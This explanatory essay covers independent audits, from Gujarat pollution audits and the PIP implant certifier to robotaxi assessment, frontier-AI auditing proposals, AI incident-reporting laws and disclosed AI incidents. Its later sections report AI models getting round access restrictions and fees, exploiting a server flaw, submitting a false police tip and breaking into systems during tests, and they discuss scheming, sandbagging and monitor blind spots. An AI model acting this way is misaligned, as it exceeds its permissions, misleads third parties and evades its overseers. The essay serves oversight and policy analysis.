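Two people can take readings from the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers. Much of a shuttle assessment, however, is judgement, such as whether the list of hazards is complete, and two honest experts may disagree. Paying assessors to agree with a second opinion might therefore reward the most conventional view. Learning how the shuttle works could also take months, so replacing the assessor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

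The size of the effect probably won't carry over either. The market in Gujarat had many small firms competing on price, whereas a large certification company has an international reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few firms, but note that it did not keep American reporting reliable before the 2008 financial crisis.

Assessors of autonomous systems, like other auditors paid by the companies they audit, have an incentive to please the client. As in other audits, a second assessor could counter this where the findings can be checked, for example by repeating the braking tests, recounting the crashes from the vehicle logs and confirming whether remote staff completed their training.

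American rules for financial auditors change less than the Gujarat trial did. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a body to oversee public companies' auditors, and regulators restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a client. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but this was not adopted. Companies still hire their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues said in 2013 that they knew of no audit market where the audited party did not do so.

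### Inspections of factories

Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, when someone on the audit team had inspected that supplier before, and when the team had less experience or training.

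This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the data do not record. But it also suggests that familiarity is a risk. An assessor who returns to the shuttle company each year will understand the vehicle better, but may also become less willing to criticise it.

Training and a cooperative approach matter as well as strictness. In a separate study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved most when the auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach. An assessor can cooperate with the shuttle's engineers by patiently explaining a fault to them, and still report it to the council.

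### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone gel breast implants. To sell them, it needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a European government has designated to assess medical devices. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD.

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland's auditors examined the purchasing department in November 2004 and at later audits, but French government inspectors, not the auditors, found the unapproved gel in March 2010.

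TÜV Rheinland replied that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test implants, and that PIP had systematically hidden the evidence. In 2017, the European Union's top court partly agreed, holding that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may break the rules. In 2018, the French criminal courts reached a final ruling that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of PIP's fraud.

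An auditor deceived by fraud can still have been careless. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The court said that checking the gel purchases would have led to surprise inspections, which would necessarily have exposed the fraud (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

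In May 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But it overturned part of the Aix judgment as contradictory. The appeal judges had blamed TÜV Rheinland for certification from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they themselves found that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) faulted another court for ruling that the duty to make surprise visits began only in September 2006.

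Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the rulings had definitively confirmed the certifier's responsibility. But TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasised that France's highest court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon, where the next rulings could also be appealed. The highest court had decided what the auditors should have done about the missing gel, but the dispute over compensation continued.

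The courts did not find that PIP's fees had led to a favourable assessment, so the case is not direct evidence about payment, but it is better evidence about auditors' access and effort. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers cited an official report that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. Incident data would therefore have given little warning, but comparing the gel purchases with the number of implants could have revealed a problem five years earlier.

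An assessor could check the shuttle company's records in the same way. If the shuttles used enough electricity for 200,000 miles and the company reported 100,000, half the driving would be missing from its records, along with any incidents during those miles.

### Oversight at several levels

Koopman's *Independence and Safety* argues that robotaxis are unlikely to be safe without effective independent oversight, and that one layer of oversight isn't enough. Someone needs to check that the design team got safety right, and someone else needs to check that the manufacturer's safety team did not approve the launch under pressure.

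Koopman gives the example of an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will get a large bonus if the launch is on time and threatens to fire anyone who delays it. The chief executive can face the same pressure from investors waiting for the launch. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, defines levels of independence that range from a different person to a different department. But someone in another department may hold stock options worth millions that a delay would wipe out.

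Koopman considers reviewers independent only if they are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence, to have had no part in engineering the vehicle, and to have a sufficiently separate chain of management. For life-critical systems, it also requires an outside body to accredit their independence. Consultants can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but not both.

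Koopman also asks what happens if the assessor says no. If a launch requires a favourable assessment, managers who want to meet the deadline have a reason to fix the vehicle, but also a reason to pressure the assessor, so a veto makes independence more important. Koopman's claim that safety never happens without independent oversight is stronger than the evidence, which consists mostly of reasoning about incentives. The Gujarat trial supports that reasoning but does not show how many layers of oversight are enough.

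In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, proposed a scheme for highly automated systems in general. Their group included researchers from NASA and a former chairman of the NTSB. The audit would cover three things:

- **Assessment:** Before launch, the developer identifies the risks to everyone the system may affect and shows how it will reduce them.
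- **Audit trail:** The system records what it does, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can analyse failures and near misses. Anonymised data would go into a public database.
- **Adherence:** The system follows the rules of each place and industry in which it works, and an oversight board for the industry settles doubtful cases.

The auditor would apply pass-or-fail rules. Insurers could refuse to cover a shuttle without an audit, courts could treat the lack of one as negligence, and regulators could fine the company or shut it down. The scheme could therefore still work if one of these enforcers were weak.

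The proposal by Falco and colleagues is less convincing on auditors' incentives. They expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations, and suggest licences that an auditor could lose for unethical conduct. Gujarat's environmental auditors had such licences and still misreported on a large scale. The proposal also leaves open who would choose the auditor. Pass-or-fail rules may even make false reporting easier, because the auditor knows what number the company needs to pass.

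### Too few qualified outsiders

The main practical objection is that outsiders know less than the company, which is why the FAA let Boeing's own employees certify parts of its aircraft. Koopman notes that a skilled engineer can tell a story that a less expert reviewer finds no fault with, and that a review board may have plenty of operational experience but only shallow knowledge of machine learning.

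The shuttle's engineers can partly solve this by explaining their software to an assessor, who decides whether the explanation is good enough. Some important checks need little specialist knowledge, as the missing gel showed. But an assessor who doesn't understand how the software learned to detect pedestrians may not know what to ask, and changing who pays the assessor won't fix that.

A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. The Gujarat trial used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If only three firms can assess a driverless shuttle, random assignment offers little protection, because the company can stay on good terms with all three. Some of them may also advise its competitors. India faces a similar problem as it extends random assignment nationwide. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists auditor capacity among the tests of whether the new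 system will work.

### Terms for the shuttle's audit

The shuttle company can pay for the audit as long as it doesn't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Gujarat has done roughly this since 2015. According to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors and the plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, says the revised scheme also includes rechecks by academic experts. The council should not choose the auditor alone, because a leader who has promised voters a shuttle also gains from a favourable verdict. A national regulator, or several cities together, could keep a shared list of auditors. Assignments of about three years would give auditors time to learn the system, and replacing part of the team each year would limit how close they get to the company.

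The fee has to cover the work. If the braking tests and log reviews need 60 days and a firm offers to do everything for the price of 20 days' work, it probably plans to skip something. Better audits cost more, but Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 in Gujarat.

The contract should let the assessor make surprise visits, test the product and inspect purchasing records, none of which European law generally required TÜV Rheinland to do. The assessor should also choose which logs and vehicles to examine, and interview staff without their managers present. The company can protect its trade secrets by letting the assessor read the software on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

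The assessor should send the same written report to the company, the council and the regulator at the same time, so that nobody can soften it first. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, India's 2025 environment audit rules do not require audit reports to be published. Under those rules, a government official's findings prevail over the auditor's if the two conflict, subject to written reasons and senior approval. Someone has to be able to correct a bad audit, but if officials can overrule a warning about the shuttle, the public should see both the warning and the officials' reasons.

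Liability should cover dishonesty and carelessness, but not every accident that follows an approval. If assessors had to pay for every injury, the few qualified ones might leave the business or reject vehicles that are safer than human drivers. Lawsuits are also slow. A French court first held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and ten years later the case was still going back to an appeal court. A regulator that is willing to act can suspend a careless assessor much sooner.

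A second assessor should repeat a random fifth of the measurements, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Someone would also have to watch the second assessor, since Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecking staff could eventually collude with auditors. For judgements that can't be checked by repeating a measurement, the regulator could track how often each assessor's approved vehicles go on to have serious incidents. With only a few assessors and a few dozen approvals, it might take many years to tell whether an assessor with a poor record was careless or unlucky.

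## Audits and incident reports at AI companies

A second assessor can repeat the shuttle's braking tests because the shuttle does much the same thing every day on a known route. Suppose the council also wants a general-purpose AI agent to process permit applications and answer residents' letters. This kind of program carries out tasks on a computer, such as searching the web, writing code and filling in forms. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the same model to customers who use it for very different work, so its track record is even harder to interpret than the shuttle's.

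The agent has no fixed operational design domain. The shuttle company can rule out icy roads or speeds above 40 miles an hour. An AI developer can forbid some uses, but it can't list the letters, websites and instructions that its agent will encounter.

There is no agreed unit of exposure for calculating AI incident rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. After a fourth came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower even though the models had not become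 safer, presumably because most of the extra transcripts came from work that gave them little chance to break into anything.

New versions also arrive quickly. The incidents at Anthropic that became public between July and October 2026 involved at least five Claude models. If the council's agent handled 200 applications a day and the developer replaced the model every 40 working days, each version would process 8,000 applications. By the 3/p rule, if none of them had a serious error, the council could be 95% confident only that the agent makes fewer than one such error in about 2,700 applications, and much of the counting would have to start again with the next version.

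The developer could cite its earlier models, but there are few of them and they were less capable. The reference-class problem is worse than it is for rockets, because a new model's most dangerous ability may be one that no earlier model had.

### A proposal to audit the whole company

Assessors can learn little from the product record, so they need other evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts audit the developers of "frontier" AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

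An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a model, for example in a cyberattack;
- a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend;
- theft of a model or of users' data;
- social effects that emerge with wide use, such as addiction to AI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as the model, because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale, while the developer's own staff are using it. This internal use may last months, and whether it is dangerous depends on who can give the model instructions, which computers it can reach and who reads its logs. Someone who tested only the model would learn none of this. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where an assessor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

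The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 describes the best current audits, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, auditors would have more confidential information and a wider view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A council that receives a favourable audit today therefore cannot rely on it to rule out the kind of deception that Volkswagen and PIP practised.

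The higher levels need deeper access. Auditors might see a model's internal workings, how the company trained the model and divides its computing power, and records of management decisions. They would also interview staff. A company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises. At present, each developer negotiates its own contract with outside testers and can substantially influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish.

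Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each should state its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. Under their proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

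The proposal gives more weight to auditors' incentives than the 2021 scheme by Falco and colleagues did. It would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and the companies. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors. An appendix covers the risks of having companies pay for their own audits, along with alternatives that Brundage and colleagues want explored urgently.

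Nobody has yet shown that such audits make AI safer, and the case for them rests largely on experience in other industries. Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would probably gain business from it. The proposal's reasoning about access still seems right, since an outsider who sees only public documents can't tell whether a company left out its bad results.

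### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

Even public documents can give a reviewer plenty to criticise if the developer sets out its argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of either.

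*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers tried to show that the case's conclusion was wrong. The reviewers, who had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, each worked about one day a week for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid adopting one another's opinions. Then they checked its logic step by step, developed their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the safety case's main supports. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to create, so the review was not a neutral test of that method.

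The reviewers had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that might come with it.

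The reviewers also found counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Each failure took only one careless change made with the right access, which an AI agent that writes code might also have.

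The test results supported narrower conclusions than DeepMind drew. Barrett and colleagues judged them moderate evidence that Gemini performed poorly on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. The tests covered few situations, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly, or "sandbagging". A sandbagging model would appear harmless in tests, much as Volkswagen's cars appeared clean in emissions tests.

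The safety case also lacked an expiry date. It relies partly on the model having no situational awareness, but the developer is working to add that ability because it makes AI agents more useful.

The third counter-case, and the one most relevant to track records, is that evidence about the product can't justify using a model capable of severe harm unless there is also evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. Tests show how the model behaved on one day, but not whether the company would notice a dangerous change next month or delay a launch because of it. Barrett and colleagues point out that aviation, car making, nuclear power and medical devices never rely on product tests alone. Common practice doesn't prove that a practice works, but the cases of Uber and Boeing support the argument. Conversely, the FDA's pilot found that a good appraisal of the company could not replace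 a review of the device.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but the published review records no reply to the criticisms. DeepMind could fairly point out that it had listed several possible objections itself, made its tests public, and argued that the case would hold in the near future despite those objections. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a launch decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They also called the case unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and a developer that had published nothing would have avoided all of this criticism.

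The review is dated April 2026, ten months after Google published its description of the model. By then, Google had released newer models. A review that starts after publication will often be too late to affect the launch.

### What AI developers must report

Once a model is in use, incident reports could correct a mistaken safety case. Three laws require, or will soon require, the largest developers to submit these reports. Each law uses the amount of training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be.

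| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
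| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other cases.

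The AI Act has separate reporting rules for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, who usually have up to 15 days to report an incident. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have backed postponing them to December 2027 for most such systems.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower. It covers:

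- theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

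The last item is the only one that can cover a near miss. A robotaxi company must tell NHTSA about a crash that does $1,000 of damage. Under SB 53, an AI developer in California would not have to report a purely financial loss of $500 million caused by its model. The high threshold means developers don't have to report every wrong answer, which would be impossible. But if they report only disasters, regulators will receive very few reports and learn little from them.

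California also keeps incident reports confidential. Its Office of Emergency Services receives them and must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so a council will not be able to look up a particular developer's incidents. Members of the public can report incidents too, which helps if they know an AI model was involved. Large developers risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

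### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

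Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on a website that follows AI incidents, explains how the model's instructions allowed it to send the tip. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic may well be right, but a detective could not have known that the tip was only an example.

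Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny. It told the police on 7 October, or 8 October by its own account, and says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

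The police have a stronger complaint about the 72-day delay than about the nine-day one. Nine days is a reasonable time to establish what happened, although Anthropic could have sent a short warning first. The longer delay means that Anthropic was running a model on live websites without promptly checking what the model submitted. Unlike firefighters, who can see the robotaxi blocking their engine, the police could not have discovered the problem themselves, because nothing showed that the tip came from an AI model.

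None of the three laws appears to have required Anthropic to report the tip, because it injured nobody and disrupted nothing important. California's deadline runs from discovery, so the 72 days would not have counted against the company even if the law had covered the event. The American crash rules have the same weakness, which let Ford miss two fatal crashes for weeks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October with other cases. The company sorted them into four categories:

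- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

In one case, a model could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a flaw in a program on the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It says they had "minimal real-world impact". Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing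 weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but without the names, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how serious the cases were.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also began moving its internal agents to more tightly controlled computers and changing how it trains its models. It built a tool that blocked every case in the report in testing. This is weak evidence about other cases, because Anthropic already knew which ones the tool had to block. Cutting off internet access protects those evaluations better because it works even against behaviour nobody has anticipated, but customers' agents need the internet to do their work.

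The earlier security incidents show why an outside check helps. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has also published one transcript from these incidents so that others can build on its analysis.

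The wider search then found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about once in 16 tries, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged. If a Claude model doesn't recognise that an action is wrong when it acts, another may miss it when reviewing the transcript.

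Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the voluntary disclosure in October but said it showed the need for independent verification. Stosz also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Philadelphia case illustrates that paper's argument for auditing the company. A test of Claude Haiku 4.5 alone might have shown that the model fills in forms, but it would not have shown that the instructions left a gap, that the company was using live websites, or that nobody would notice for ten weeks.

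### Grades for AI companies

A council that can't commission an audit might use a published scorecard instead. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means having a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people.

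The institute collected public documents, news reports and results of safety tests, and sent the companies a questionnaire. A panel of eight outside experts then graded each area. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for existential safety.

The index makes it easy to see which companies have published a safety policy or protect employees who report problems. But most of its evidence comes from the companies, and the graders can't check it against confidential files. A company that publishes more gives the graders more to reward. This is a useful incentive to publish, but a well-written policy may earn credit even if no one follows it. The institute's campaigning probably influenced the choice of questions in the index, though that does not make the grades wrong.

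No published study seems to have tested whether companies with higher grades go on to have fewer incidents. Counting public incidents would be a poor test, because companies that disclose less would look better. Anthropic and OpenAI both had the highest grade. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins and a false police tip within months of receiving it. OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. During a security test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge.

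Public databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database lists 16 reports of a single incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a security test. The number of reports reflects publicity more than danger. Like the FDA's database of device reports, the AI Incident Database also lacks any measure of exposure.

A fairer test would have the same outside team run the same trials on every company's models and search a random sample of each company's transcripts. Even then, eight companies would be a very small sample. If three of them later had serious failures, there would be an 18% chance that all three were among the five with the lowest grades, even if the grades were unrelated to the failures.

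The council can still use the index to decide what to ask the developer of its permit agent. For example, if the developer gets credit in the index for monitoring its models, the council could ask how long that monitoring took to detect past incidents and who outside the company has checked the answer.
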